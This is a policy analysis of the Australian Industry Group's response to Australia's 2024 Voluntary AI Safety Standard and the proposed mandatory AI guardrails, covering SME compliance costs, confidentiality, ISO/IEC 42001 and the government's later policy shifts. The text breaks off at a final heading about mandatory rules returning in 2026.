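# The Australian Industry Group's response to Australia's Voluntary AI Safety Standard

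## The voluntary standard, the mandatory proposal and Ai Group

The Australian Industry Group (Ai Group) is a national employer association. The "Ai" stands for "Australian Industry", not artificial intelligence (AI). On 5 September 2024 the Australian Government published two documents on how organisations should manage the risks of AI. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) (the voluntary standard) is guidance without legal force, and consists of ten practices that the government calls guardrails. The same department's *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) (the proposals paper) proposed making nearly the same ten practices compulsory for AI in high-risk settings.

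Ai Group replied to the proposals paper in a submission dated 4 October 2024, which does not name the voluntary standard (Ai Group, 2024). Web searches found no Ai Group statement on the standard from September 2024, though one may exist. Its view of the voluntary standard therefore has to be largely inferred from what it wrote about the mandatory proposal, and the reliability of that inference depends on how closely the two lists match.

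### Who Ai Group represents

Ai Group traces its history to 1873, when employers formed the Iron Trades Employers' Association after a general strike over the eight-hour day. It took its present form in July 1998, when the Metal Trades Industry Association of Australia merged with the Australian Chamber of Manufacturers. Its members include manufacturers and firms in construction, engineering, telecommunications, IT, transport and labour hire.

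Ai Group's *Technology Adoption in Australian Industry* (2024), a survey report from the same month as the submission, says that Ai Group and its partner organisations together represent more than 60,000 businesses employing more than 1 million staff. The employer organisation that Ai Group has registered under workplace law had 2,909 members on its register in June 2024 and 2,803 a year later, according to its annual filing, the Fair Work Commission's *Financial Report for the year ended 30 June 2025* (2025). The two sources count different things, and neither reconciles the figures. The larger figure is probably best read as the number of businesses Ai Group and its partners speak for, not the number that have joined Ai Group itself.

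Ai Group's members range from large international companies to family-run small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). Its submission on AI focuses mostly on the SMEs.

Ai Group's interest in AI rules follows from its members' role as employers. Its *Submission Response to the Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* describes AI as the latest in a series of changes to work that includes electrification, mechanisation and digitisation, and says Ai Group represented businesses through all of them. Under the government's proposals paper, software that scans CVs and determines whether a person is suitable for a job would count as high-risk. Automated rostering could also count, for instance if the system took no account of an employee's caring duties, and so might software that evaluates workers' performance for decisions about their employment. Software that fills in payroll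 forms from attendance records probably would not. A manufacturer that has never built an AI product could therefore come under the mandatory rules because of the software it uses to hire or manage staff.

### The ten voluntary guardrails

The government's National AI Centre published the voluntary standard for all Australian organisations that develop or use AI. In plain words, the ten guardrails are as follows:

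1. **Accountability.** Put someone in charge of the organisation's use of AI, write an AI strategy and train staff.
2. **Risk management.** Assess the harm each AI system could do in the way the business actually uses it, and repeat the assessment over the system's life.
3. **Data and security.** Check the quality and origin of the data behind the system, and protect privacy and cybersecurity.
4. **Testing.** Decide in advance what counts as acceptable performance, test against it before deployment, and keep watching afterwards for changes in behaviour.
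5. **Human oversight.** Make sure a person can step in when necessary.
6. **Informing users.** Tell people when AI plays a part in a decision, when they are dealing with an AI system and when AI has generated content.
7. **Challenge.** Give people whom the system affects a way to contest its use or its results.
8. **Supply chain.** Share with other organisations in the supply chain what they need to know about data, models and systems to manage the risks.
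9. **Records.** Keep an inventory of AI systems, with documentation that lets outsiders check compliance.
10. **Stakeholder engagement.** Find out who the system affects, consult them throughout its life, and look for unwanted bias and barriers to access.

The wording of the guidance is often that of an obligation. Organisations "must" keep records and "must" repeat their risk assessments, and an organisation has to adopt all ten guardrails before it has completely adopted the standard. But the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The 10 guardrails* is explicit that the standard, being voluntary, creates no new legal duties. A business could ignore it without breaking any law, while privacy, consumer, anti-discrimination and other existing law went on applying to its use of AI as before. (On 21 October 2025 the department published the Guidance for AI Adoption, which updates and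 simplifies the standard and sets out six practices.)

The document was more than advice, because the department also presented it as a guide to what future legislation might look like and noted that some of the paperwork might later be used in compulsory assessments. In *The Albanese Government acts to make AI safer*, Ed Husic (2024), then minister for industry and science, likewise presented the standard as a way to give businesses certainty ahead of mandatory guardrails. A business reading the two documents together in September 2024 had good reason to see the voluntary list as preparation for the compulsory one.

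Husic's release describes the standard as practical guidance for businesses whose use of AI is high-risk, but the standard itself covers all organisations and all uses of AI. Its text is a better guide to its scope than the release.

The department wrote the standard first for deployers, which are organisations that use an AI system in their business or to supply a service. Developers build AI systems or models, and an organisation can be both. During drafting, the department heard that deployers, who make up the majority of Australian businesses using AI, had the greatest need for guidance. It left the more complex guidance for developers to a later version. Most deployers buy their AI from someone else, so the standard also advises on procurement. Under the second guardrail, for example, a business should find out how its supplier manages risk and write the agreed processes into the contract.

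This emphasis suits Ai Group's members, most of which presumably buy AI rather than build it. The procurement advice also means that the voluntary guardrails could affect firms that never chose to adopt them. A large customer that follows the standard may ask a small software supplier for test results or data records as a condition of sale, which would make providing them a contractual duty.

### The proposal for mandatory guardrails

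The proposals paper was open for consultation for four weeks and did not change the law. It covered which AI is high-risk, what organisations should have to do about it, and what kind of legislation should impose those requirements.

The department proposed two routes by which AI could count as high-risk. The first applies where the use of a system is known or foreseeable. An organisation would judge that use against six principles, the first five of which each describe a kind of harm:

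- (a) harm to a person's human rights;
- (b) harm to a person's physical or mental health or safety;
- (c) adverse legal effects on a person, defamation, or effects of similar weight;
- (d) harm to groups of people or to the collective rights of cultural groups;
- (e) harm to the economy, society, the environment or the rule of law.

The sixth principle, (f), concerns how severe and extensive those harms would be, including how likely they are and how well the organisation has reduced them. Separating high-risk uses from the rest depends largely on this principle, because many business tools could cause some harm of the first five kinds.

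The alternative to principles was a fixed list of high-risk uses, as in the European Union's AI Act and a Canadian bill of the time. A list is easier for a business to check itself against, but the department worried that it might cover harmless uses in a listed field, such as a minor administrative tool in a hospital or a recruitment office. Principles avoid this but require each organisation to make its own judgement. The department asked respondents which approach they preferred.

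The second route concerns general-purpose AI, meaning models that people can use, or adapt for use, for a variety of purposes, such as the large models behind chatbots. The first route does not work for these models because nobody can foresee all their uses and judge them in advance. The department therefore proposed to apply mandatory guardrails to all general-purpose models, but its consultation asked whether the guardrails should cover every such model and whether a technical threshold would be a better test. One suggestion was a threshold based on computing operations, possibly 10^25 or 10^26. Most highly capable models come from outside Australia, so the duties on their developers would have fallen mainly on foreign companies.

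Developers and deployers of AI that counts as high-risk by either route would have had to follow ten guardrails. The department meant to divide the work according to who could best control each risk. For example, a deployer that rents access to a model over the internet can hardly test its training data, so the developer would do that.

The paper then offered three ways to put the guardrails into law:

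**Option 1, existing frameworks.** Each government agency would review the laws it administers and add guardrails where they were missing. Businesses already know these laws, and the rules could fit each sector. But regulators might define the same terms differently or give AI a low priority. Duties that apply before a product reaches the market would also be possible only where the underlying law allows them, as the law on medical products does.

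Under **Option 2, framework legislation**, Parliament would pass one new law defining high-risk AI and the guardrails, but these provisions would apply only once it had amended other laws to refer to them. Existing regulators would enforce them using their existing penalties. This would create common definitions but leave some gaps, because a regulator without power over AI developers would not gain any.

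**Option 3** was a separate AI Act that would impose the guardrails directly, with an independent AI regulator (a new body or an existing one with wider powers) to enforce them. The Act could reach developers and apply across the economy. Setting up the regulator would take time and money, and the Act might duplicate existing duties, though the department thought exemptions for well-regulated sectors could reduce that risk.

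The department did not pick one. It did judge that Option 3 would bring the most consistency.

Ai Group's seven-page reply is signed by Louise McGrath, the group's head of industry development and policy. It covers all three matters in the paper: the definition of high-risk AI, the guardrails and the legal options. It also has sections on the costs and benefits for SMEs, commercial confidentiality, international alignment and workplace relations. Ai Group emphasised SMEs partly because the department had acknowledged that record keeping can be a major burden for them and had asked for ways to reduce it.

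Another industry body, the Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA, 2024), did comment on both the proposals paper and the voluntary standard. The AIIA, which had taken part in the government's temporary expert group on AI, welcomed them on the day they came out. It urged the government to bring in the mandatory guardrails before the next election.

### How far comments on one list apply to the other

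The first nine guardrails have the same headline wording in both lists, apart from a comma. The department aligned the voluntary list with the proposed mandatory one so that businesses could start on practices the law might later require.

The two lists differ in the tenth guardrail, which is stakeholder engagement in the voluntary list and conformity assessment in the mandatory one. A conformity assessment checks that an organisation has met the stated requirements. Under the department's proposal, the developer, an outside body or a government regulator could carry it out. It would have to take place before a high-risk system went on the market, at intervals afterwards, and after any change that significantly affected compliance. The organisation would then receive a certificate it could show to the public.

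The proposals paper urges developers and deployers to consult the people their systems affect, but does not make this a guardrail. The voluntary standard contains steps on testing, transparency and record keeping that would prepare a business for a conformity assessment, although it does not include one.

Under the shared headlines, the mandatory version also includes regulatory duties that go further than the general practices in the voluntary list. Its eighth guardrail would require deployers to report adverse incidents and significant failures to the developer. Under the ninth, organisations would have to give their records to the authorities on request, and anyone training a very large model with potentially dangerous capabilities would have to tell the government.

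Ai Group's remarks therefore apply best to the voluntary standard where they concern the practical work involved. A small firm that needs a template to set up a risk management process needs one whether or not the process is compulsory. The same is true of advice on which records to keep or how to deal with bias in data.

Objections to compulsion in the mandatory proposal apply less well to the voluntary standard. A business that finds a voluntary guardrail too expensive can delay it or adopt only part of it, so it chooses how much of the cost to bear, unless a customer contract requires the guardrail. An employer association could therefore consistently oppose the cost of a legal duty while welcoming voluntary guidance on the same subject.

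Ai Group's comments on which AI counts as high-risk do not apply to the voluntary standard, which covers every use of AI. Neither do its comments on certification or the three legal options. The submission does not comment on stakeholder engagement as a duty of businesses, so Ai Group's view of the tenth voluntary guardrail is unknown.

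## Ai Group's comments on the guardrails and their cost

Ai Group accepted the purpose of a guardrail under eight headings, and in most cases asked for a version that small firms could manage. It did not ask the government to drop any of the guardrails. Its firmer objections concern the definition of high-risk AI, the cost to SMEs and the sharing of confidential information.

### The eight headings

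Ai Group agreed that organisations should set up and publish an accountability process. It wanted the requirements to scale with business size, with simplified reporting for smaller businesses. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources had already written that these processes should take business size into account, but had not said what a small firm could leave out.

Ai Group called a risk management process "critical" and raised no objection to it. It asked the government for templates or frameworks, which would mainly help firms without a risk specialist.

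Ai Group also supported the measures on data quality and origin. It wanted guidelines on bias in training data that SMEs could realistically follow, and asked that any new duty fit with existing data rules for businesses. Under the department's division of work, a firm that only uses AI (a deployer) would have a lighter duty, because it would have to check and protect only the data it adds to a model itself.

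Ai Group was more critical of testing and monitoring, although it called both vital. It proposed that the government set up a central repository where firms would report and share test results and significant incidents, which it expected to reduce the burden on each company. It objected that a continuing duty to monitor individual systems would tie two companies together for longer than usual, which could deter SMEs from building AI.

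On transparency, Ai Group wrote that telling people about AI "can be useful" for building trust. It asked for standard ways of labelling AI-generated content, simple enough for businesses to apply and for consumers to understand. It also wanted the rules to differ by field, because informing people may not be practical in an emergency. The department had acknowledged that labelling techniques were immature and proposed to require only best efforts. With a standard method, a small firm would know what counts as enough, though the government would have to keep the method up to date.

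Contestability is one of the few areas where Ai Group itself recommended a requirement. It said organisations should have to offer clear channels for complaints and redress, with simpler procedures for SMEs. It described these processes as important where no human oversees the decision, while the department's guardrail is not restricted to such decisions. Ai Group's wording leaves unclear whether it wanted that restriction. If it did, a rejected job applicant could not use this guardrail to challenge a shortlist that software produced and a manager formally approved.

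Ai Group accepted that record keeping is necessary for accountability. It asked which records organisations should keep and for how long, given what SMEs can manage and what other laws already require. The proposals paper lists the types of record but says only that organisations should keep them over the system's lifecycle. Ai Group did not comment specifically on the department's suggestion to let SMEs keep less detailed documentation, as the EU does. The department had partly answered the question for firms using the voluntary standard by listing what an inventory should record about each AI system, including its purpose, the people accountable, the datasets, the test results and the dates of review.

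Finally, Ai Group called conformity assessments a valuable form of quality assurance and proposed a government certification program with tiers based on a company's size and resources. The department already planned a certificate, so only the tiers are new. They are hard to reconcile with the risk-based approach Ai Group asks for elsewhere. A very small company can sell CV-screening software to hundreds of employers, and the harm to a wrongly rejected applicant does not depend on the developer's size. Lighter paperwork for small firms would be easier to defend than weaker checks, but Ai Group did not say which it meant.

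Human oversight and transparency between firms in the supply chain are the two guardrails without their own headings. Ai Group mentioned human oversight only in its remark about contestability, so it took no position on whether a person must be able to step in. It raised concerns about supply-chain transparency in its objection to long commercial ties and in a later passage on confidentiality, but did not say whether it accepted that guardrail's purpose.

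### High risk as a yes-or-no category

Ai Group supported using principles to define high-risk AI and asked for examples and case studies to show how they apply, but it opposed a binary category. It argued that treating all AI risk as equally high, or all consequences as equally catastrophic, departs from existing models of risk management and does not help companies or consumers make informed decisions. It offered Australia's fire danger ratings as a better way to communicate risk, with four levels from moderate to catastrophic, each with advice on what people should do.

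The objection is only partly fair to the proposal. The department did not treat all AI as high-risk, and its sixth principle takes into account how severe, widespread and likely the harm would be. Ai Group still has a reasonable point, because a system either comes under the mandatory guardrails or stays outside them, and one just over the threshold would face the same ten guardrails as one far above it. The department said that the guardrails should be tailored to a system's risk profile, but it did not set any levels.

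The fire comparison has limits, however, because a fire agency sets one rating for a whole district, while under the proposals paper each organisation would judge its own use of AI. Two firms could therefore rate similar systems differently. More levels would also mean more boundaries to dispute. Ai Group did not say how many levels it wanted, who would assign them or which guardrails would apply at each.

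Ai Group found it understandable that the department had included general-purpose AI models, but wanted clearer indicators for identifying them, such as technical capability and potential impact. Otherwise, a model that several industries use might count as general-purpose even if it can do very little.

### The cost to small firms

Ai Group argues that, to comply with the guardrails, an SME might have to hire a compliance officer or consultant with money it would otherwise spend on research or expansion. Larger competitors have more resources for compliance, so SMEs could become less competitive. Ai Group also says some new firms might not bring their AI products to market, which would leave customers with less choice. Existing firms could find it harder to deliver their products and services while they changed their operations.

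The comparison with larger firms depends on Ai Group's unstated assumption that much of the compliance work is a fixed cost. Documenting an AI system takes about as long whether the developer sells it to five customers or 500, so the cost per sale is much higher for the small seller.

Ai Group does not estimate the cost in dollars or hours, describe any member's experience, or separate developers' costs from deployers' costs. The last distinction matters because most Ai Group members presumably buy their AI, and the department assigned developers what is probably the most expensive work, including testing the model, documenting its training data and carrying out the first conformity assessment. It is plausible that the guardrails would raise members' costs, but Ai Group gives no basis for judging whether a typical member would need a few days of work or a new employee.

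To reduce the cost, Ai Group proposed:

- grants or subsidies for training, technology upgrades and consultants;
- simpler compliance processes, with templates, checklists and online resources;
- introduction in phases;
- a task force to collect feedback from SMEs.

Grants move the cost to taxpayers and phased implementation postpones it, whereas simpler processes could lower it. The task force might supply the missing figures.

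Ai Group also conceded four benefits for SMEs that comply: more trust from customers and investors, better risk management, easier access to new markets, and an advantage over competitors that do not adopt the guardrails. SMEs can manage risk better without being compelled to comply. The competitive advantage also fits a voluntary standard better than a mandatory one, because once the law requires every developer of a high-risk system to comply, compliance sets apart only those that started early.

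The table below applies the same test to the costs, sorting them by whether a firm would also incur them under the voluntary standard. Ai Group did not make this distinction, so the sorting is an inference from the two government documents.

| Cost | Under the voluntary standard | What legal compulsion would add |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance spending | Staff time, training, testing and records for each guardrail the firm adopts | Conformity assessments, records for regulators, advice on whether a system is high-risk |
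| Disadvantage against larger firms | Possible where large customers prefer suppliers that follow the standard | Applies to every SME with a high-risk system |
| Barriers to entry | Only where customers insist on the standard | No sale of a high-risk system before a conformity assessment |
| Disruption | The firm chooses when to make changes | The law sets the date |

Compliance spending is the cost that carries over most clearly. One of the department's fictional examples in the voluntary standard shows what the work might involve. A retailer with 50 employees and annual turnover of $3.5 million wants a chatbot for its website. Its head of sales takes a course on responsible AI, consults the people the chatbot could affect, tests it with a planned discount, finds bias in its answers and assesses the risks. She then limits the chatbot to internal use. The example doesn't mention a consultant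 or estimate how much time she spent.

In a September 2024 *Neural Notes* column for SmartCompany, Jones quotes KomplyAi founder Kristen Migliorini as saying that implementing the voluntary standard would be "no small feat" for businesses. KomplyAi sells AI compliance software and so has an interest in saying this, but the example of the retailer also suggests that implementation would be difficult.

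### Confidentiality and continuing ties

Ai Group's confidentiality objection applies to businesses of all sizes. Sharing detailed test data and performance figures may reveal proprietary information to competitors. The data may also contain customer information or trade secrets that could be misused after a security failure. Ai Group adds that SMEs may lack the staff and money to share data safely, which largely repeats its argument about cost.

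Ai Group asked for standard confidentiality agreements that would limit the use of shared data to regulatory compliance, wider use of anonymisation, financial support and simpler reporting. Anonymisation would protect the customers or workers who appear in the data, but it would do little to protect the developer's own confidential information, which may include how often its product fails.

The department had partly anticipated the objection. Under its eighth mandatory guardrail, the information developers give to deployers must take account of the need to protect trade secrets and commercially sensitive information. In the voluntary standard, the department similarly asks developers to share as much as possible, including relevant test results, while protecting commercially sensitive information. It is still unsettled who decides whether a test result is too sensitive to share, and a developer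 with a weak product would have an obvious reason to claim that its results are too sensitive.

The complaint about long commercial ties also applies to the voluntary standard. The department advises buyers to agree with suppliers on who monitors a system, write this into the contract and schedule reviews until the system's end of life. Software subscriptions already involve this kind of relationship, so the objection is strongest where a supplier sells a product once and expects no further involvement.

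Ai Group proposed a central repository for sharing test results, but later in the same submission it warned that sharing test data could expose trade secrets. If only the regulator had access, much of this conflict would disappear. But other firms could then not use the results to avoid repeating tests, which is the most obvious way a repository would save them work. A repository limited to serious incidents, or to tests of widely used models, might be a workable compromise. Ai Group did not specify who would have access or how much detail firms would submit.

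The savings from sharing results are also limited in practice, because a system's results at one site may not predict its performance at another. In another of the department's fictional examples, a manufacturer builds a camera system to detect hazards in its factory. The system raises too many false alarms in a pilot plant because the lighting, camera angles, wall colours and equipment differ from those in its training data.

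### A worked example

In this invented example, a firm with 30 employees sells an AI tool that inspects welds through a camera. A large trailer manufacturer buys it to decide which tow bars may leave the factory. A missed crack could injure someone, so we will assume the tool counts as high-risk.

The two firms agree that the tool must find at least 95% of cracked welds in testing. Real cracks are rare, so the supplier produces 200 cracked samples using the manufacturer's steel. The tool finds 192 of them, or 96%, and passes. The supplier would also need a conformity assessment before the sale under the mandatory proposal, but not under the voluntary standard. Even under the voluntary standard, the manufacturer would probably ask for the test results, because the department advises deployers to request them.

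**Monitoring.** In the third year, the manufacturer switches to a steel that reflects light differently. Its inspectors check a batch by hand and find that the tool caught only 16 of 20 cracked welds, or 80%. The manufacturer stops relying on the tool and reports the failure to the supplier, as both versions of the guardrails would call for. The supplier's engineers must then find the cause, retrain the model and test it again. If the change significantly affects compliance, the mandatory version would also call for a new conformity assessment.

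Ai Group objects to this kind of tie. If the supplier sold the tool with a one-year warranty, it is now doing unpaid work on an old product. A maintenance fee would solve much of the problem if the manufacturer agreed to pay it. The manufacturer probably cannot retrain the model itself, so ending the relationship would leave it with a tool that misses one crack in five.

The supplier documents its training data, design decisions and test results. The manufacturer records who is accountable for the tool and how it is used, and keeps a log of incidents. Both sets of records are sensitive. Test results for each type of crack show the tool's weaknesses to a customer that may be comparing it with rival products, and the incident log shows how many faulty tow bars the manufacturer makes. Under the proposed mandatory guardrails, the authorities could ask to see both.

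Ai Group's proposed template would shorten this supplier's work on records, and its proposed lower certification tier might make the assessment cheaper. The central repository would probably help little, since the tests depend on one manufacturer's steel and lighting.

### The two technology associations

The AIIA had welcomed both government documents on the day of their release, and it replied to the consultation on the same date as Ai Group. Its *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024) was much more critical of the definition of high-risk AI than Ai Group's response was. The AIIA found the principles too ambiguous, partly because they do not make clear whether a system must meet one or all of them. It wanted high risk to mean a clear and imminent threat of harm, with a short list of specific uses alongside the principles. It also opposed treating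 all general-purpose AI as high-risk, whereas Ai Group asked only for better indicators.

The two associations agree that small firms need help. The AIIA proposed funding for testing and audits, legal assistance, tax relief and regulatory sandboxes, in which a business can test an AI system before it has to meet every rule. Like Ai Group, it did not estimate the cost of compliance. It was more specific than Ai Group about conformity assessment, and opposed mandatory audits by outside bodies because AI auditors have no agreed professional standards and no organisation to enforce them. Ai Group's certification program would face the same problem if it relied on outside auditors.

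On confidentiality, the AIIA objected mainly to disclosing training data, and argued that testing a model's outputs is a better guide to its performance. Ai Group is concerned about sharing the tests. A customer or regulator could partly meet both objections by running its own tests without seeing the developer's, but someone would have to pay for the additional testing.

The Tech Council of Australia, which represents technology companies, supported the voluntary standard by name. In its *TCA Summary*, a briefing for members, it backed the release of both the standard and the mandatory proposal. The open questions it listed, about thresholds for high risk, whether firms would assess themselves, and enforcement, all concern the mandatory proposal. In a statement reported by Jones, its chief executive, Damian Kassabgi, said the consistency between the two sets of guardrails would help industry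 adopt them.

These endorsements are not directly comparable with Ai Group's submission, because both associations gave them when the documents came out. The Tech Council of Australia was still planning to collect its members' views over the following four weeks, and the AIIA became more critical once it replied in detail.

Ai Group's silence on the voluntary standard is also weak evidence of opposition, since it had some part in preparing it. In the standard's acknowledgements, the department's National AI Centre thanks Ai Group, the AIIA and the Tech Council, among others, for guidance and input into the consultation. This contribution does not necessarily mean that Ai Group endorsed the result.

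## International standards and existing law as the basis for AI rules

Ai Group wanted few rules specific to Australia or to AI. In its 2024 submission, it asked the government to align the guardrails with international standards and put them mostly into laws that businesses already follow. By December 2025, it considered existing law strong enough. The government took the same view that month, but announced new mandatory rules in July and November 2026, mostly for data centres and developers of the most advanced models.

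### ISO/IEC 42001 and the guardrails

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and checks through which an organisation controls the AI it builds or uses. The organisation must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, ensure staff are competent, and keep documents. It must also audit itself periodically and correct any problems it finds. An annex lists more specific controls, and the organisation must explain in writing which it applies and why it leaves out the rest.

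An outside certification body can then audit the organisation and issue a certificate. The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI, not how well a particular system works. The supplier of the weld-inspection tool in the earlier example could be certified even if its tool missed one cracked weld in five, although the supplier's own procedures should then require it to investigate.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources says the ten voluntary guardrails align with ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The NIST framework is voluntary guidance from 2023 that divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST does not certify organisations against it.

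The first three guardrails show how close the match with ISO/IEC 42001 is:

| Guardrail | What the voluntary standard asks for | Related requirements in ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Accountable leaders with enough resources, a record of their competence, and a process for finding and correcting deficiencies | Leadership, resources, competence and corrective action |
| 2. Risk management | Criteria for acceptable risk, an assessment of each system, an impact assessment where people could come to harm, and reassessment after significant changes | Risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment |
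| 3. Data and security | Documented requirements for each system's data quality, provenance and preparation | Annex controls on the same three subjects |

The department uses the term "AI management system" in its first guardrail. Its third guardrail includes purely Australian content, under which organisations should apply the Australian Privacy Principles and the Essential Eight, a government model for cybersecurity, to each AI system and document any rights that First Nations communities have over the data. A firm with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would therefore have done much of the work for the first two guardrails but would have more to do on the third. Getting the certificate would still require an audit, even for a firm that had adopted all ten guardrails.

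Ai Group's submission does not mention ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST framework, so it does not show whether Ai Group thought the Standard fit well with them. The omission is a little surprising, because Ai Group asked for a government program to certify organisations that comply with the guardrails. Organisations could already be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, and recognising that certification might have spared exporters a second audit.

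### Ai Group's case for international alignment

Ai Group described alignment with international standards as "paramount". It argued that different rules in different countries can stop data from moving across borders, which makes it harder for businesses to use data from abroad. In its view, harmonised rules would free businesses from conflicting or duplicated requirements and could attract foreign investment and partnerships. Australia could also work with other countries on global standards for problems such as bias and accountability. Ai Group added that complying with the guardrails could help SMEs meet international requirements and so enter new markets.

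Avoiding duplication is the most convincing argument for aligning the guardrails with international standards. If the weld-tool supplier also sold to a factory in Germany, it would want to document its training data and risk assessments once, in a form that both customers accept. The guardrails would also help exporters gain market access only if they matched requirements abroad. The argument about data flows is weaker because whether a company may send personal data overseas depends mainly on privacy law, which aligning the guardrails would not change.

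Ai Group did not say which countries Australia should align with. The choice matters because the European Union had passed a dedicated AI Act by 2024, while the United States had no general federal AI law. Matching the EU's legislation would have favoured a separate Australian Act, which Ai Group did not choose. International standards partly avoid the need to choose between countries, because a firm can follow the same standard under different legal systems, but a country can still add legal duties that the standard does not cover.

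Louise McGrath, who signed the submission, discussed standards again in a 2026 episode of Ai Group's podcast *DBrief* with Rod Balding, the head of Standards Australia. According to the takeaways Ai Group published with the episode, alignment with international standards reduces trade friction, but local adaptation remains necessary in areas such as climate and safety conditions. The takeaways also describe standards as part of geopolitical strategy in AI, cybersecurity and quantum technology. They are weak evidence of Ai Group's policy on AI standards because they summarise a conversation and mention AI only in passing, but they suggest that Ai Group would accept some Australian additions to an international standard. The privacy and cybersecurity steps in the third guardrail could be such additions, but Ai Group has not said so.

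### A blend of two legal options

Ai Group recommended combining two options for making the guardrails law: Option 1, adding them to existing laws one by one, and Option 2, a framework law with common definitions. It thought a framework would bring some consistency and make amending other laws more efficient. But it wanted a specific approach in certain fields, particularly workplace relations, to avoid unintended consequences. It did not explain how the combination would work, but presumably the framework law would supply the definitions for most fields, while the government reviewed workplace law separately.

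Ai Group reasoned that workplace law is already very prescriptive and complicated. Commonwealth, state and territory laws cover many matters, including minimum conditions, discrimination, health and safety, and surveillance, and employers must also follow industry awards and enterprise agreements. Ai Group argued that these rights and obligations depend on one another, and that lawmakers had typically developed them to balance the interests of industry and workers. A general AI law could disturb that balance. For example, a new right to challenge an automated roster might overlap with the dispute procedure in an enterprise agreement, leaving the employer unsure which to follow.

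Ai Group had made a separate submission on AI at work, *Inquiry into the Digital Transformation of Workplaces* (2024), to a parliamentary inquiry that June. In its October reply, it used a survey to suggest that AI would not greatly change employment. Of the businesses surveyed, 62% expected no net effect on headcount, but more expected a decrease (23%) than an increase (15%).

Treating workplace relations separately could have changed much of the proposal's effect on Ai Group's members, because it would have covered the software they use to hire and manage staff. Ai Group did not ask for an exemption, and a review of workplace law could have produced duties as strict as those in a general AI law. But a review would have kept the decision within a field where employer associations have long experience and influence.

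A Senate committee on AI reached the opposite conclusion in November 2024. Its *Final report* (Parliament of Australia, 2024) recommended Option 3, a dedicated law for high-risk AI across the whole economy. The committee wanted high risk defined by principles and an open-ended list of uses, explicitly including general-purpose models. The Australian Government (2026) did not table its response until 1 April 2026, after it had dropped the mandatory guardrails.

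The main advantage of a separate Act is that it would have extended regulation of developers, which the framework option would not have done. This matters to employers that buy AI from those developers. If a hiring tool discriminates, the rejected applicant can complain about the employer under anti-discrimination law, but an Australian regulator may have little power over the foreign company that trained the model. A separate Act could have required the developer to test for bias before the sale. Ai Group's members would have faced more rules under such an Act, but they might also have bought safer products. Ai Group did not discuss this trade-off.

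### "Regulating the behaviours, not the technology"

The debate moved towards Ai Group's view in 2025. On 5 August the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, released an interim report, *Harnessing data and digital technology*. Its draft recommendations were to build on existing law, finish checking that law for gaps, and treat AI-specific regulation as a last resort. The commission also called for a pause on the mandatory guardrails.

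Ai Group's chief executive, Innes Willox, welcomed "regulating the behaviours, not the technology" in an undated release, probably issued within days after the interim report. Ai Group argued that existing regulation covers many of the behaviours people cite as risks of AI, such as misinformation, discrimination and unfair practices. For example, a business may not misrepresent its products, whether it uses a fax machine or an AI tool. Ai Group repeated the argument later in 2025 when it released a report on how companies were using AI.

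Support for the commission's approach extended beyond employers. The Law Society of NSW (2025) also backed it, and wanted any gaps closed in technology-neutral terms. The Australian Computer Society (ACS) agreed with technology-neutral regulation but objected to the pause. Its chief executive, Josh Griggs, warned that delay could undermine public confidence and leave industry uncertain.

The fax-machine comparison works well for misleading advertising, where a customer can see the claim and show that it is false, but less well for a job applicant rejected by software. Discrimination is just as unlawful when it happens through software, but the applicant may not know that software was involved, and the employer may not know how it ranked the candidates. Existing law mostly prohibits the harmful result and leaves the organisation to decide how to avoid it. The guardrails on testing, disclosure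 and records address this problem by asking organisations to act before anyone complains.

ISO/IEC 42001 and the voluntary standard could fill some of that space without new legislation. The law would prohibit the harm, and businesses would choose a standard to help them prevent it. This arrangement would fit Ai Group's support for existing law and international standards, although Ai Group has not set it out. Its weakness is that businesses that are already careful are probably the most likely to adopt a voluntary standard.

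Ai Group was most forceful about the workplace. Before the government's economic roundtable in 2025, the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) called for new rules on AI at work. Ai Group said these rules would let unions decide whether and how industry could adopt the technology. It also opposed using government purchasing to favour businesses that had agreements with unions on AI. Willox accepted that involving workers would sometimes be beneficial, but said that in other cases it was neither feasible nor desirable. Ai Group's 2024 submission had asked for a specific approach to workplace relations, and by 2025 the group was mainly opposing new workplace duties.

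In a joint statement with three other business bodies, Ai Group also rejected four recommendations from Jobs and Skills Australia, a government agency. The four bodies objected to centralised government stewardship of the transition to AI, which they said would add layers of bureaucracy, but they welcomed the agency's approach to building AI skills.

### The National AI Plan

The government published its National AI Plan in December 2025 and dropped the mandatory guardrails. It chose to rely on existing laws and regulators, with a new AI Safety Institute to advise them. *Keep Australians safe*, the plan's chapter on safety from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, gives the institute the job of monitoring and testing AI, sharing what it learns about risks, and helping regulators make sure AI companies comply with Australian law.

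Willox called the plan "pragmatic and impactful". Ai Group was pleased that the government shared its view that existing technology-neutral law was "robust enough" to protect people and businesses from what it called the perceived dangers of AI. It described the institute as a safety net that would keep regulators informed as the technology changed.

This position departs from what Ai Group had written fourteen months earlier. Both options it had proposed blending assumed the law had gaps. It had also recommended requiring organisations to provide channels for complaints about AI decisions. Most of this would be unnecessary if existing law were robust enough.

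Ai Group's position may have changed less than it appears. The proposals paper asked how to make the guardrails compulsory, and Ai Group chose from the options offered, leaving out the separate Act and its possible new regulator. Once the government was willing to drop the guardrails, Ai Group no longer had to choose among those options. It consistently preferred adapting familiar laws, and its acceptance of a framework law seems to have been a compromise. Ai Group has not explained the difference.

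Ai Group's own comments on privacy are harder to reconcile with the phrase. In its release on the Productivity Commission, Ai Group had complained that the current rules give individuals and organisations no real agency over their data and reduce compliance to ticking boxes. Privacy law is one of the main existing laws that apply to AI. Ai Group could reasonably want to reform it without wanting an AI law, but this would still mean that existing law was not yet adequate in an important respect.

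Researchers at the ADM+S Centre, which studies automated decision-making, criticised the government in July 2026 for abandoning the guardrails with almost no explanation. They pointed out that the proposal came from two and a half years of consultation and expert advice, and that the consultation had found existing laws inadequate for the risks of AI. In its December 2025 release, Ai Group did not address that finding or name a specific law that would cover the gaps.

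### The return of mandatory rules in 2026

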